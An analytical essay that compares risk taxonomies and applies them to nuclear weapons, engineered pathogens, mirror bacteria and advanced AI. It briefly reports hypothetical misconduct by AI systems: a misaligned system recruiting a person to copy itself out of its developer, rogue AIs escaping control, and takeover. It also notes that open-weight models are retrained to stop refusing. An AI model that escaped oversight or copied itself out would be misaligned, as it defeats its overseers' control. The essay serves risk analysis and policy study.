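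*An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (Hendrycks, Mazeika and Woodside, 2023) divides these risks into four categories, each with a different kind of cause. Malicious use has an intentional cause, and an AI race between companies or states has an environmental or structural one. Organizational risks, such as a leak from a laboratory with a poor safety culture, have an accidental cause. Rogue AIs, systems that escape human control, have an internal cause, meaning one that comes from the technology itself. The first three causes closely resemble the triad.

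Hendrycks and colleagues call all four of their causes "proximate", which obscures the reason for having a structural category. Zwetsloot and Dafoe introduced structure to look past the immediate cause of a harm to earlier ones. In one of Hendrycks and colleagues' examples, a race leads a company to spend less on information security, one of its AI systems leaks, and someone with malicious intent gets hold of it. The race is the most distant cause in this example. The categories therefore work better as labels for the links in a chain of events than for whole disasters.

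Bostrom's concern with the number of people able to cause harm also appears in the malicious-use category of *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks*. The paper argues that the chance of an engineered pandemic is proportional to the number of people with the necessary skills and access. This is a good approximation while the chance is small, but it fails when catastrophe is nearly certain, because a probability cannot exceed one. The paper also describes a research team that releases an AI system with biological skills in the hope of saving lives, making an attack possible even if most other teams would have held back. The team is reckless rather than malicious, so this is another case where one category includes causes that belong to another.

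Sorting AI risks by cause is also older than the triad. Hendrycks and colleagues cite an earlier taxonomy by the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy for their list of causes. Critch and Russell, who date it to 2015, say he considered dangers that arise intentionally, by mistake or from a system's environment. They object that he assumed a system's creators share a single intention, which may not hold when several systems with different creators interact.

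### Causal sorting in 2025 and 2026

The triad's outline can still be seen in the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, part of a series that governments began after a summit in 2023. The report, which more than 100 experts helped to produce, divides the risks of general-purpose AI into misuse, malfunctions and systemic risks, and says these categories are "not exhaustive or mutually exclusive". Misuse includes fraud, manipulation, cyberattacks and help with biological or chemical weapons. Malfunctions include unreliable output and loss of control. Systemic risks include damage to the labour market and to people's ability to make their own choices.

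The report uses "systemic" differently from "structural", to mean risks that result from the widespread use of capable AI across society and the economy. A race between two laboratories fits this definition poorly, because it could be dangerous long before anyone used their systems widely. The report treats the pressure to put speed before caution as a difficulty of managing risk, rather than listing it among the risks, whereas Zwetsloot and Dafoe had put that kind of pressure at the centre of their third perspective. The European Union's AI Act uses "systemic risk" in another sense, for the danger of large-scale harm from general-purpose models, which is a matter of severity rather than cause.

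The boundaries are also loose in practice. The report discusses manipulation under malicious use, but includes harms that nobody intends, such as users' dependence on AI. It has no threshold like Bostrom's, so it covers pornographic deepfakes in the same category as biological weapons.

Google DeepMind's 2025 safety approach covers four areas: misuse, misalignment, mistakes and structural risks. Shah and colleagues in effect split the accident category by what the AI system knew. In misalignment, the system knowingly causes harm that its developer did not intend. In a mistake, it does not realize what its actions will lead to. In their example of a mistake, a system running a power grid overloads a transmission line because it does not know the line needs maintenance.

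Shah and colleagues split risks this way to group those that call for similar remedies. They think that defending against a hostile person differs greatly from defending against a hostile AI system. When there is no adversary, as with mistakes, they expect ordinary testing and safety engineering to handle most cases. They state that their list "is not a categorization" and that many real cases will be mixtures. For instance, a misaligned system might recruit a malicious person to help it copy itself out of the company, and developers should then use the defences for both misuse and misalignment.

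This is a good answer to Clarke for anyone choosing defences. An engineer does not need to know whether a danger is mostly misuse or mostly misalignment if the company can guard against both. The answer is less helpful to someone who wants to know each area's share of the total risk, or who has money for only one defence.

Other recent work sorts risks only partly by cause. The headings in *Frontier AI Safety and Governance 2026* (2026) include "Misuse and Criminal Risks", which names a cause, but also "Information Integrity Risks" and "Critical System Risks", which name what AI might damage. Such headings may help officials see which institutions need protection, but they overlap. If a criminal used a deepfake to trick an engineer into shutting down a power station, the incident would belong under all three.

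## Nuclear weapons and engineered pathogens under both classifications

Nuclear and biological weapons have a long record of attacks, accidents and near misses, so we can apply both classifications to real events as well as hypothetical ones. Neither technology fits into a single category. A nuclear war could begin with a calculated decision, a faulty sensor or mutual fear. A state or a terrorist could use a pathogen as a weapon, or a laboratory could release the same pathogen by mistake.

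### Why bombs stayed with states

Making the fissile material for a nuclear bomb, either plutonium or highly enriched uranium, takes a large industry. Bostrom notes that, as far as anyone knows, only states have ever had nuclear weapons.

Secrecy did much less to limit the spread. The Soviet Union tested its first bomb four years after the United States. Spies in the Manhattan Project helped, but the Soviet Union still had to build the plants. Bostrom, citing the historian David Holloway, writes that it would have succeeded within another year or two without the spies.

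Fissile material is also the best warning that a state is building a bomb. Allison and Herzog (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons Proliferation*, point out that a state can assemble a weapon in a small laboratory that outsiders would struggle to find. However, enriching uranium or extracting plutonium usually requires big installations or releases traces that inspectors can detect. Even so, inspectors largely missed Iraq's secret programme until 1991.

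Enriching uranium with lasers could weaken this barrier. Bostrom would discourage research on it because a process that used less energy or space would make secret production easier, and he doubts that slightly cheaper nuclear power would make up for that. But even a much cheaper process would not by itself create a Type-1 vulnerability. If each bomb killed a million people, attackers would need about 1,200 bombs to reach Bostrom's threshold. A few terrorist groups with one bomb each could do terrible harm, but far less than that.

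### Secure retaliation

Because states hold nuclear weapons, the main danger is Type-2a, and how great it is depends on how much a government could gain by striking first. According to Bostrom, until the mid-1960s American plans for a crisis leaned much more towards a pre-emptive strike on Soviet nuclear forces than they did later. By then both superpowers had forces that could survive an attack and retaliate, which many strategists believe made the standoff more stable.

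Different ways of protecting nuclear forces had very different side effects. The United States briefly kept some nuclear bombers in the air at all times, which was expensive and increased the risk of accidents and unauthorized attacks. Hardened silos protected one side's missiles, but a large number of those missiles could threaten the other side's. Submarines and, from 1985, Soviet missiles on road vehicles were harder to find.

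Missiles in silos could reward the side that strikes first if each missile carries several warheads. Suppose, as a simplified example, that each side has 1,000 missiles in silos and that destroying a silo takes two warheads. If each missile carries one warhead, an attacker who fires everything destroys 500 silos and has nothing left, while the victim still has 500 missiles. If each missile carries ten warheads, the attacker can destroy all 1,000 silos with 200 missiles and keep 800.

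Submarines may have been less safe than people thought. Bostrom quotes a former commander of the US Pacific Fleet who said that, for a time, the United States knew exactly where the Soviet missile submarines were. If so, stability depended partly on a false Soviet belief that the submarines were hidden. That belief would still have made Soviet leaders less afraid of losing everything in a surprise attack, but it would not have restrained an American government that knew where the submarines were.

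### How close the Cold War came to nuclear war

The American and Soviet arsenals peaked at about 70,000 warheads in 1986. There were also several false warnings of attack. In November 1979, American early-warning computers showed a massive Soviet attack because data from a training exercise had entered the live system. In September 1983, a Soviet satellite system reported five American missiles. Stanislav Petrov, the officer on duty, judged the report to be a mistake, partly because a real attack would have involved far more missiles.

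During the Cuban missile crisis of 1962, the captain of a Soviet submarine wrongly concluded that war had begun. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) recalls that another officer, Vasily Arkhipov, had to talk him out of firing a nuclear torpedo. It also quotes Robert Kennedy, who thought that a decision within 24 hours would have been "filled with far more risks" than the one his brother's government reached over 13 days. Leaders warned of incoming missiles have only minutes to decide how to respond.

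President Kennedy later put the chance that the Cuban missile crisis would have led to nuclear war at between one in three and one in two. Bostrom also cites a 2013 estimate by Carl Lundgren, based on a set of near misses, that the superpowers had a less than 50 per cent chance of avoiding nuclear war. The two estimates are compatible. If the crisis had a one in three chance of ending in war, a one in four chance of war during the rest of the Cold War would bring the overall chance of peace down to 50 per cent (2/3 × 3/4 = 1/2). A 50 per cent chance of war over 45 years is an average risk of about 1.5 per cent a year.

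The international security scholars Kenneth Waltz and John Mueller held that the probability of nuclear war was very low throughout. Waltz thought that fear of retaliation made leaders extremely cautious, and Mueller thought that leaders had little wish for another world war anyway. They can also read the near misses differently. In the Petrov incident, a satellite system gave a false alarm, but Petrov caught the error, so the episode is evidence of both a dangerous machine and a working check on it.

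The absence of war does not settle the dispute. Someone who initially thought that the chance of peace was equally likely to be 50 per cent or 99 per cent should, after learning that peace held, still give the 50 per cent figure a probability of about one in three (0.5/(0.5 + 0.99)). Kennedy's odds are a participant's impression, and Lundgren's method requires someone to judge how close each incident came to war. The evidence is strong enough to reject high confidence that the danger was negligible, but not to establish a specific probability of war.

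Even pessimistic estimates put the chance of nuclear war only somewhat above one half over decades, which falls short of the "extremely likely" required for a black ball. Bostrom calls the actual invention of nuclear weapons a grey ball. The Cold War had the structure of a Type-2a vulnerability, since powerful actors had the means to cause devastation and some incentive to use them, but secure retaliation kept that incentive weaker than in Bostrom's hypothetical "safe first strike" scenario.

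### Four nuclear dangers under the triad

The bombings of Hiroshima and Nagasaki, the only nuclear attacks in history, were deliberate. Whether they were misuse under Zwetsloot and Dafoe's definition depends on whether they were unethical, which people have debated ever since. Szilard wanted the United States to demonstrate the bomb over an uninhabited area instead. Bostrom's scheme does not require a moral verdict, since the bombings were far below his threshold.

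A war that began with a false alarm would be an accident in the narrow sense that a warning system did something unintended, but it would also have structural causes. A false alarm is most dangerous when a government expects to lose its missiles if it waits. A government whose submarines would survive an attack can wait to see whether the attack arrives. Governments could reduce the risk by building better computers, so that false alarms are rarer, and by protecting their forces, so that each alarm is less dangerous. In Bostrom's scheme the war would be Type-2a, because governments that trusted one another would not have kept missiles ready to launch.

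A terrorist who explodes a stolen warhead commits misuse. The theft does not create a Type-1 vulnerability, because it does not help the next terrorist. Warheads are few and guarded, and many have electronic locks. The attack could reach Bostrom's threshold if the victim blamed a nuclear rival and retaliated, but the resulting war would have more to do with relations between the states than with the thief. Legal control of the weapons can also change hands without theft. Bostrom notes that during the attempted coup against Mikhail Gorbachev in August 1991, the plotters at one point held all three briefcases used to authorize a Soviet nuclear attack.

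The nuclear arms race is the clearest structural case, because it would have cost both sides enormous sums even if no one had misused a weapon or had an accident. Bostrom puts the worldwide cost at well over $10 trillion. A government that disarmed alone would have saved money but faced an armed rival. Still, the race was not always destabilizing, since it also produced the submarines that made retaliation more secure. For Bostrom's purposes, the kind of weapon matters more than the competition.

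Defences can be destabilizing as well. A state that expected its missile defences to stop most of a weakened enemy's retaliation would have less to lose by attacking first. Zwetsloot and Dafoe list the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty of 1972, which limited such defences, among the cases in which rivals staved off the unintended effects of a new technology.

### Is the barrier to acquisition weakening?

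Allison and Herzog ask whether AI could help more states build a bomb in secret. They worry that it could replace scarce experts and, together with 3D printing, make secret plants smaller and harder to notice. They do not expect it to remove the need for fissile material. AI could also help inspectors by searching satellite images and trade records.

Their model compares two scores. P measures a state's ability to hide a programme and starts at 20. D measures the world's ability to find one and starts at 50. The chance of detection is

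0.10 + 0.90/(1 + e^(0.4(P − D))),

which is almost 100 per cent at the start, 55 per cent when the scores are equal, and close to 10 per cent when P is far ahead. P grows smoothly towards a ceiling of 120, because physics and the supply of materials limit even a state with excellent AI. D rises by only 5 points and then 4, because governments have tended to improve detection in bursts after a crisis.

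Allison and Herzog assume that the yearly rate of secret attempts is 5 per cent, equivalent to about ten technically advanced states each having a 0.5 per cent chance of starting one. They vary how fast P initially doubles and whether governments make three much larger investments in detection within six years. In some versions, states also try more often once hiding becomes easy. The table gives the chance of at least one undetected attempt within ten years.

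| Time for P to double | Ordinary detection | Large investment | Ordinary detection, more attempts | Large investment, more attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 36 months | 16% | 0.3% | 16% | 0.3% |
| 25 months | 23% | 12% | 30% | 12% |
| 7 months | 33% | 32% | 76% | 59% |

Investment in detection nearly eliminates the risk when P grows slowly and hardly helps when it grows fastest. Much of the last row follows from the assumptions, however. At a fixed rate of 5 per cent a year, there are 0.5 attempts on average in ten years, and inspectors always catch at least a tenth of them. The average number of undetected attempts therefore cannot exceed 0.45, which corresponds to a 36 per cent chance of at least one. The model's result of 33 per cent is close to that maximum because the model assumes that hiding soon becomes easy, so the result is little evidence about AI.

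The 5 per cent rate has some support. Allison and Herzog count four serious secret programmes discovered since 1991. Two of these began before 1991, and the other two give a rate of about 6 per cent a year. The count excludes undiscovered programmes. Allison and Herzog call the model a heuristic and not a prediction, and they acknowledge Montgomery's contrary suggestion that states may struggle to fit new technologies into nuclear programmes, as many did with earlier ones. They reply that general-purpose AI is already widely used, so states are likely to have people who know how to work with it.

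Even if Allison and Herzog are right, their findings point to a larger Type-2a danger, not to "easy nukes". Nine nuclear states form 36 pairs that could come into conflict, and twelve would form 66, though many of those pairs would be friendly. If inspectors could no longer reassure a government that its rival had no secret programme, that government would also have a stronger reason to start its own. Under the triad, this is a structural harm, and it could occur even if the rival had never used AI to hide anything.

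### Biological attacks, a state programme and a leak

Small groups that have tried to use biological weapons have had much less success than they hoped for. Aum Shinrikyo, a Japanese cult, sprayed anthrax bacteria from a Tokyo building in 1993, apparently without killing anyone. In 1995 it attacked the Tokyo subway with sarin, a chemical weapon, killing more than a dozen people and injuring thousands. The cult had the motives of Bostrom's apocalyptic residual, as well as wealth, trained scientists and several years to prepare, but it could not make an effective biological weapon.

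In 2001 somebody posted letters containing anthrax to American journalists and politicians. Five people died and 17 others fell ill. The FBI concluded that the sender was Bruce Ivins, a scientist at an army biodefence laboratory, who killed himself before prosecutors could charge him. A later scientific review found that the laboratory evidence alone did not prove where the anthrax came from. If the FBI was right, the attacker was a skilled biologist with a career to lose, and Amodei's argument implies that few killers fit that description.

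Aum Shinrikyo's attack and the 2001 anthrax letters were both misuse, and both were tiny by Bostrom's standards, but they call for different precautions. Aum had many willing people but too little skill, so keeping skills and materials scarce was a real protection. An insider already has both, so screening staff matters more. Bostrom notes that the United States tightened its vetting after the letters. He adds that an attacker can still look for a country with laxer rules, and that the controls still focus on microbe samples when information is becoming the greater concern.

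The Soviet Union had far greater resources. It signed the 1972 treaty banning biological weapons and then secretly expanded its programme, which came to employ tens of thousands of people and included work on smallpox and plague. Preparing such weapons was misuse on almost any view. The programme also had a structural side, since former participants have said they assumed the United States was cheating too. If the Soviet leadership had had a strong incentive to use a civilization-devastating agent, the case would have been Type-2a.

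In April 1979, anthrax leaked from a military plant in the Soviet city of Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. Officials blamed contaminated meat, but after the Soviet Union collapsed, investigators traced the victims' movements and found that most had been in a narrow strip downwind of the plant. The leak was an accident under the triad. Even if it had killed a billion people, it would have been Type-2a rather than Type-0, because rivalry led to the plant and a well-coordinated world would have had no use for a secret anthrax plant.

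### What contagion changes

Anthrax hardly ever spreads from person to person, so the number of victims depends on how many people the release reaches. A contagious disease spreads beyond the people first exposed, so the attacker's resources no longer limit the damage, which depends mainly on R, the average number of people each infected person goes on to infect.

If R is below 1, each round of infection is smaller than the last and the outbreak dies out. An outbreak that begins with k people infects about k/(1 − R) in total. If R is 0.8, ten initial cases lead to about 50 and a thousand lead to about 5,000, so the harm is proportional to the number of people the attacker infects directly.

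If R is above 1, the outbreak can keep growing until it runs out of people to infect. In a simple model where people mix at random and do not change their behaviour, the share z of the population that eventually catches the disease satisfies

z = 1 − e^(−Rz).

With R at 2, z is about 80 per cent. The equation does not include the initial number of cases. Starting with a thousand cases instead of ten brings the epidemic forward by six to seven doubling times but barely changes its final size. An outbreak that starts with a single case may die out by chance, but once the disease is established, one careless technician can cause about as much harm as a large state programme.

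At that value of R, the disease would have to kill about 19 per cent of those infected to reach Bostrom's threshold. A single release could reach it, which is why "moderately easy bio-doom" can count as Type-1 while "moderately easy nukes" may not.

The model exaggerates in one important respect, because people respond to epidemics. In 1978 Janet Parker, a photographer at the University of Birmingham's medical school, caught smallpox in a building that contained a smallpox laboratory, and died. Officials vaccinated and isolated her contacts, and only her mother also fell ill. The prompt response and an existing vaccine kept R below 1. With such defences, the harm again depends on the size of the release.

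For states, contagion normally weakens the incentive to attack because the disease may come back to the attacker's own population. It works somewhat like an automatic second strike. A government that had secretly vaccinated its people would have much less to fear, just as a missile shield would reduce the fear of retaliation. A vaccine that everyone has therefore reduces the danger of both attacks and accidents, while a vaccine that only one state has could help to create a Type-2a vulnerability. (This comparison is an inference, since Bostrom does not discuss vaccines in connection with "safe first strike".)

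### Mirror bacteria before and after the warning

Many biological molecules can exist in two mirror-image forms, left-handed and right-handed, and living things nearly always use only one. A mirror bacterium would be made entirely of the opposite forms. Nobody has built one, and in December 2024 a group that included the synthetic-cell biologists Kate Adamala and John Glass warned in *Science* against doing so.

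They worry that immune systems, and the viruses and predators that keep ordinary bacteria in check, might fail to recognize a mirror bacterium because they all recognize molecules largely by shape. Slashdot's *Scientists Discuss Next Steps to Prevent Dangerous 'Mirror Life' Research* repeats the warning that such a bacterium might invade many ecosystems and kill people as well as many kinds of plants and animals. The scientists said only that they could not rule this out. The Straits Times' *Mirror life and why we should avoid creating it* explains that a mirror bacterium would also be at a disadvantage, because it would find fewer nutrients it could use.

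The history of the mirror-cell project makes it a better test of Type-0 than the atomic bomb. Adamala and Glass, in *Mirror Bacteria Research Poses Significant Risks, Dozens of Scientists Warn*, write that they began working towards a mirror cell in about 2018. They wanted to understand life by rebuilding it. The work seems to have been attractive without a war or a race with a rival, so a perfectly coordinated world might well have funded it. If they had succeeded before anyone noticed the danger, and if the worst fears are correct, responsible people whose work had passed ordinary scrutiny would have caused a disaster.

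A mirror bacterium would qualify as Type-0 only if it could feed itself outside the laboratory, because Type-0 requires devastation to be the default outcome. The most direct way to find out whether it could would be to make one, but that experiment might be impossible to undo. Indirect studies of mirror molecules and immune responses can reduce the uncertainty but may not remove it.

Publication of the warning about mirror bacteria changed their classification. Scientists who know of the risk and coordinate well would now presumably stop, so a later disaster could no longer be Type-0 in the strict sense. Most of those involved seem to have stopped. The Biologist's *Danger in the mirror* reports that the scientists who issued the warning do not believe anyone is now actively trying to create mirror bacteria.

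The remaining danger depends on who might create mirror life anyway. According to a summary in Homeland Security News Wire of the RAND study *A U.S. Strategy to Prevent the Creation of Mirror Life*, Kalra, Crawford and colleagues (2026) expect that some people might reject the warning, trust their own safeguards, or want a biological weapon they believe they could control. A state that wanted such a weapon would fall under Type-2a. If the work became easy enough for small groups, members of the apocalyptic residual could make it a Type-1 vulnerability.

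A well-meaning scientist who disbelieves the warning does not fit neatly into any of the four types. He intends no harm and may not be seeking an advantage over anyone, but his colleagues would have stopped him if they could. Bostrom and two co-authors call this problem the "unilateralist's curse". When people share the same goals and any of them can act alone, the one who most underestimates the danger decides for everyone. If 20 laboratories could make a mirror bacterium and each had an independent 5 per cent chance of wrongly judging it safe, the chance that at least one would do so would be 64 per cent (1 − 0.95^20). Under the triad, an escape from that laboratory would still be an accident.

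Potential attackers could also learn from the warning that mirror bacteria might be worth having. Bostrom calls this an information hazard and notes that risk assessment can itself increase risk in this way. Suppose, for illustration, that without the warning there was a 20 per cent chance that well-meaning scientists would cause a disaster, and a 0.1 per cent chance that attackers would. If the warning cut the first figure to 4 per cent and raised the second to 1 per cent, it would have reduced the total from about 20 to about 5 per cent. Publication can therefore be right even if it makes malicious use ten times as likely.

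The timing favours publication, because very few attackers could use the idea of mirror life soon, whereas scientists could change their plans at once. In January 2025 the Congressional Research Service (2025), which advises the US Congress, reported that mirror life was not yet feasible and that some scientists thought it more than ten years away, even with extensive investment. According to the news agency UNIAN, Adamala said that the aim was to start a global conversation while there was time. Silence might have failed anyway. Bostrom observes that when some scientists tried to keep details of bird flu research out of print, the dispute may have drawn more attention to those details.

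Governments and scientists have not yet turned the warning into a binding ban. Carnegie Endowment (2025) proposed an international code of conduct and voluntary commitments by scientists and funders, with regulation of the key enabling technologies to follow after more discussion. Kalra and colleagues urge the United States to involve China and other scientific powers early, since an agreement among allies alone might provoke the competition it was meant to prevent. They also warn that even the first living mirror organism might be impossible to control, so a policy that waits for evidence of harm would come too late. The Straits Times article, from October 2026, still called for global rules and screening of synthetic DNA orders, while leaving scientists free to make mirror molecules for medicine.

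### How cases move between categories

The table classifies the cases above under both schemes. For events that did not reach Bostrom's threshold, the last column gives the type a much larger version would have.

| Case | Under the triad | In Bostrom's typology |
|---|---|---|
| Nuclear war after a false alarm | Accident with structural causes | Type-2a |
| One stolen warhead destroys a city | Misuse | None, unless it starts a wider war |
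| Nuclear arms race | Structural | Type-2a if it rewards striking first |
| Anthrax letters of 2001 | Misuse | Type-1 if many people could do the same with a far deadlier agent |
| Sverdlovsk leak | Accident with structural causes | Type-2a |
| Mirror bacterium escapes, no warning given | Accident | Type-0, if devastation is the default |
| Mirror bacterium escapes from a weapons race after the warning | Accident with structural causes | Type-2a |
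| Small groups learn to make mirror bacteria easily | Misuse, if they release them on purpose | Type-1 |

Cost mainly affects how many people can act. Cheaper enrichment would first add states to the Type-2a danger, and would approach Type-1 only if small groups could make weapons in large numbers. A contagious agent would approach Type-1 after a much smaller drop in cost, because a single successful attack may cause enough harm. Under the triad, a deliberate attack is misuse however many people could carry it out.

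Mirror bacteria ceased to be a Type-0 risk once scientists recognised the danger, although the bacteria were no easier to build. Under the triad, an escape would be an accident both before and after the warning, but it would be much harder to excuse now. Defences can make a technology less dangerous or more so. Widely shared vaccines and quick isolation of the sick make a devastating epidemic less likely whether its source is a terrorist, an army or a laboratory leak, but a defence that protects only one side may give that side a reason to attack.

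## Advanced AI as a tool in human hands

The same AI system could help a lone attacker, an army or millions of ordinary businesses, so its place in Bostrom's typology depends on who uses it and what they want, even if it does exactly what its users ask. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025), in *Against racing to AGI*, list five ways in which artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning systems at least as good as the most competent humans at every kind of thinking, might lead to catastrophe. Making the systems obey people would by itself remove only one of the five, a takeover by the systems. The other four are misuse by whoever controls AGI, a preventive war to stop a rival from getting it, a series of disruptions that ends in collapse, and a gradual transfer of power from people to machines.

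### What AI adds to a small group

The best direct evidence on small groups comes from a randomized trial of 153 beginners in biology, which Hong and colleagues published in February 2026. Participants attempted a series of tasks in a physical laboratory, some with help from AI models and the rest with only the internet. About four people with AI (5.2 per cent) completed the core sequence, compared with about five without it (6.6 per cent). With so few successes, the trial would probably not have detected even a doubling of the completion rate.

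The estimate for single tasks is more favourable to AI. Help from a model multiplied the chance of success on a typical task by about 1.4, with an interval of 0.74 to 2.62. Small differences matter because making a weapon takes many steps. If three such tasks all had to succeed, and their outcomes were independent, a factor of 1.4 on each would make overall success 2.7 times as likely, while the ends of the interval would give combined factors of 0.4 and 18. The trial gives no sign that AI turned beginners into capable biologists, but it does not rule out an effect large enough to worry about. It also tested models from mid-2025. Developers have since released much stronger ones, and no comparable trial of 2026 models seems to have appeared.

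In its June 2026 system card for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, Anthropic considered a different kind of attacker. It wrote that Mythos 5 without its safeguards "can significantly uplift well-resourced threat actors", though it judged that the model had not crossed the company's threshold for novel chemical or biological weapons. This is a developer's assessment of its own product, so it is weaker evidence than a trial, but it covers a newer model.

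Both findings are classed as misuse, but they affect the total danger differently. As an invented example, suppose that 20 well-resourced groups each have a 1 in 100 chance of causing a devastating epidemic, and that 10,000 groups of beginners each have a one in a million chance. The chance of at least one success is then 18 per cent among the well-resourced groups and 1 per cent among the beginners. AI that doubled every group's chance would raise these figures to 33 and 2 per cent, so nearly all the extra danger would come from groups that were already capable. If AI instead made each group of beginners 100 times as likely to succeed, the chance of at least one success among them would rise from 1 to 63 per cent.

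In Bostrom's typology, AI that greatly helped beginners make biological weapons would move the world towards Type-1. AI that helped well-resourced groups could do so too if those groups resembled Aum Shinrikyo. If the user is a government that wants such a weapon for ordinary strategic reasons, the danger falls under Type-2a.

### From a few users to many

Bostrom expects some dangerous technologies to be hard to use at first. For several years, perhaps only specialists in one kind of laboratory would have access, and screening job applicants more closely could allow time to prepare other defences. An AI company has a similar period of control while nobody else has a comparable model, because it can monitor its customers and refuse dangerous requests. That period ends when somebody releases a comparable open-weight model, whose trained parameters anyone can download. Users can run such a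 model in private and retrain it to stop refusing.

Open-weight models are not far behind the best closed ones. In September 2026 Artificial Analysis, a firm that compares AI models, gave Claude Opus 5.5 the top score of 58 on its general index. SiliconANGLE reported the same month that Xiaomi claimed a score of 46.3 for its open-weight model MiMo-V2.6-Pro. The gap of about 12 points does not directly show how many months behind open-weight models are, and a general index may be a poor measure of skill in biology.

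Suppose the lag in biology is one year. A June 2026 model that could help only experts would have an unguarded equivalent in June 2027, which any well-resourced group could use. If companies built a model in 2028 that greatly helped beginners, society would have until 2029 to prepare, much less than the several years Bostrom had in mind.

Theft could make the period even shorter. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum report that experts generally put AI companies at level 2 or 3 on a five-level security scale, where level 5 means resisting the most determined efforts of a well-resourced state. Competitors can also train their own models on a leading model's answers. They therefore argue that no country is likely to get far enough ahead to dominate the others, which would reduce the Type-2a risk. But a model that one state can steal from another may also reach smaller groups, which would increase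 the Type-1 risk.

Someone who has the model is still far from having the weapon. Most of the novices in the trial failed at the lab work even with plenty of advice available. Large models also need specialized chips, and *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) compares these chips to uranium because governments might keep track of both. But running a trained model takes far fewer chips than training one, and people don't need any chips to follow instructions that are already written down.

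### AI and nuclear retaliation

Bostrom names AI as a possible source of a future "safe first strike", along with biological weapons, swarms of killer drones and manufacturing that places individual atoms. He also cites the political scientists Keir Lieber and Daryl Press, who argue that better sensors, data processing, AI and drones are already threatening nuclear deterrence, especially for states with small and unsophisticated arsenals.

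Hendrycks and colleagues describe what such a threat might look like. In a "transparent ocean", an attacker would know where every missile submarine was. AI might also locate missile launchers that move by road. A simple calculation helps explain why small forces are more exposed. If an attacker has the same independent chance of destroying each submarine, its chance of destroying all of them is as follows:

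| Chance of destroying each submarine | 2 submarines | 5 submarines | 10 submarines |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 25% | 3% | 0.1% |
| 90% | 81% | 59% | 35% |
| 99% | 98% | 95% | 90% |

One breakthrough in detection could expose a whole fleet at once, so real searches would not be independent, and having more submarines gives less protection than the table suggests. The attacker also might not need to destroy every submarine if its missile defences could stop the surviving missiles. In *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, William MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse add that a state that expected its rival to build the same defences soon would have a reason to strike while it still had the advantage.

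There are good reasons to doubt that AI will make a first strike safe. A government with a 90 per cent chance of destroying every submarine would still run a 10 per cent risk of losing cities. AI can also help the defender hide. Hendrycks and colleagues worry about a "fog of war machine" that produces elaborate deceptions, but a state could use the same deceptions to protect its submarines. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum also cite Jeffrey Ding and Allan Dafoe, who studied earlier general-purpose technologies and thought it rather unlikely that a country could quickly turn progress in AI into military dominance. Military strength depends heavily on large numbers of weapons, and progress in robotics has been comparatively slow. A rival with only slightly worse AI might also find countermeasures in time.

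This second group of arguments is about what AI will be able to do, but leaders act on what they believe it can do. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum note that deterrence might be undermined if a government merely believed an enemy could find its missiles. A worried government would keep its forces ready to launch at shorter notice and take more ambiguous warnings seriously. Military AI could also speed up decisions until leaders had no time to use a hotline. But AI advisers might be more reliable than frightened people. MacAskill and Moorhouse add that AI might let states make binding promises, such as a treaty that both sides' automated forces verifiably obey.

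The evidence supports concern about small arsenals more strongly than it supports a prediction that deterrence between the largest powers will fail. If that deterrence did fail, the case would be Type-2a in the vulnerable world typology and mainly structural under the triad.

A state might also go to war over a rival's AI before the rival had any new weapon. Such a war would be preventive, meaning a response to a rival's growing power, rather than pre-emptive, which means a response to a strike that seems imminent. Hendrycks and colleagues recall that Bertrand Russell, usually a pacifist, proposed preventive nuclear strikes on the Soviet Union, and that the United States seriously considered crippling China's nuclear programme in the early 1960s. They think fear of a rival's AI could similarly tempt leaders to sabotage or bomb the rival's data centres. This is again a Type-2a danger, even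 if the AI in those data centres would never have harmed anyone.

### Seizing power without many helpers

Even a dictator needs soldiers, police and officials, and they can refuse orders or change sides. MacAskill and Moorhouse argue that AI could remove this dependence. A ruler with automated forces that obeyed only him could suppress any uprising. An elected leader might use such forces to stay in office. An insider might hide instructions in their software, or a foreign enemy might take control of them by hacking. A leading technology company might build an army from scratch.

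The need for helpers protects societies from coups because any helper might expose the plot. If a coup needs 100 people and each has an independent 5 per cent chance of informing the authorities, the chance that nobody does is 0.6 per cent. If automated forces reduce the number of people needed to five, that chance rises to 77 per cent. MacAskill and Moorhouse add that such a regime could last because the ruler could keep a copy of a loyal AI model and use it to replace his automated staff repeatedly, whereas human supporters grow old and change their minds.

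Weaker AI can already shift power in the same direction. *Current and Near-Term AI as a Potential Existential Risk Factor* (Bucknall and Dori-Hacohen, 2022) described how face recognition and predictive policing were giving states more knowledge of their citizens and more power over them.

Doubts about whether one country could dominate the world only partly address this danger. A president who wants to overthrow his own country's constitution needs better forces than his opponents at home have, and it may not matter to him that another country has equally good AI.

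The seizure of power is clearly misuse under the triad, but it is harder to place in Bostrom's typology. The actors are powerful and have ordinary motives, which suggests Type-2a, but a seizure of power need not cause mass deaths, and world GDP might rise. Bostrom's closest examples are regimes that kill their own people once AI police and robots have removed the usual restraints. A regime with the same tools might instead let its people live comfortably, but they would have no way to make it do so. If that regime were also permanent, it could meet the stricter, existential version of Bostrom's hypothesis without any mass killing.

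A seizure of power over the whole world could be both a grave case of misuse and a way out of the semi-anarchic default condition. Bostrom writes that, as far as his hypothesis is concerned, it would in theory be satisfactory if one superpower became dominant enough to impose a stabilization scheme on everyone else in an emergency. But he also warns that if a pernicious ideology captured a world government, political progress might end for good.

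### Gradual disempowerment

People could also lose control without anyone seizing it. Kulveit and colleagues (2025) call this gradual disempowerment. In Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum's summary, each AI system does what its user wants, but competition and coordination failures lead people to rely on AI more and more, until the economy and other social systems no longer respond to human wishes.

Much of this resembles Type-2b. Many people and companies would each take a small step, such as replacing an employee, and the incentive could be far stronger than the 1 per cent gain in income that Bostrom thinks might tempt half the world. MacAskill and Moorhouse imagine a $100,000 robot that can do a manual job paying $50,000 a year. Because it works almost round the clock, they value its output at five salaries, or $250,000 a year. After $25,000 in running costs, it would pay for itself in less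 than six months. Present robots cannot do this, but if such robots existed, a business that refused to buy them would soon struggle against competitors.

The damage fits Type-2b less well. A company that replaces a worker may harm that worker, but the wider harm is that employers and governments come to need people slightly less. Billions of such steps might produce a very rich world in which most people have no influence. This would not be devastation by Bostrom's main definition unless people eventually starved because they were no longer needed, though a permanent loss of control might qualify under the existential version.

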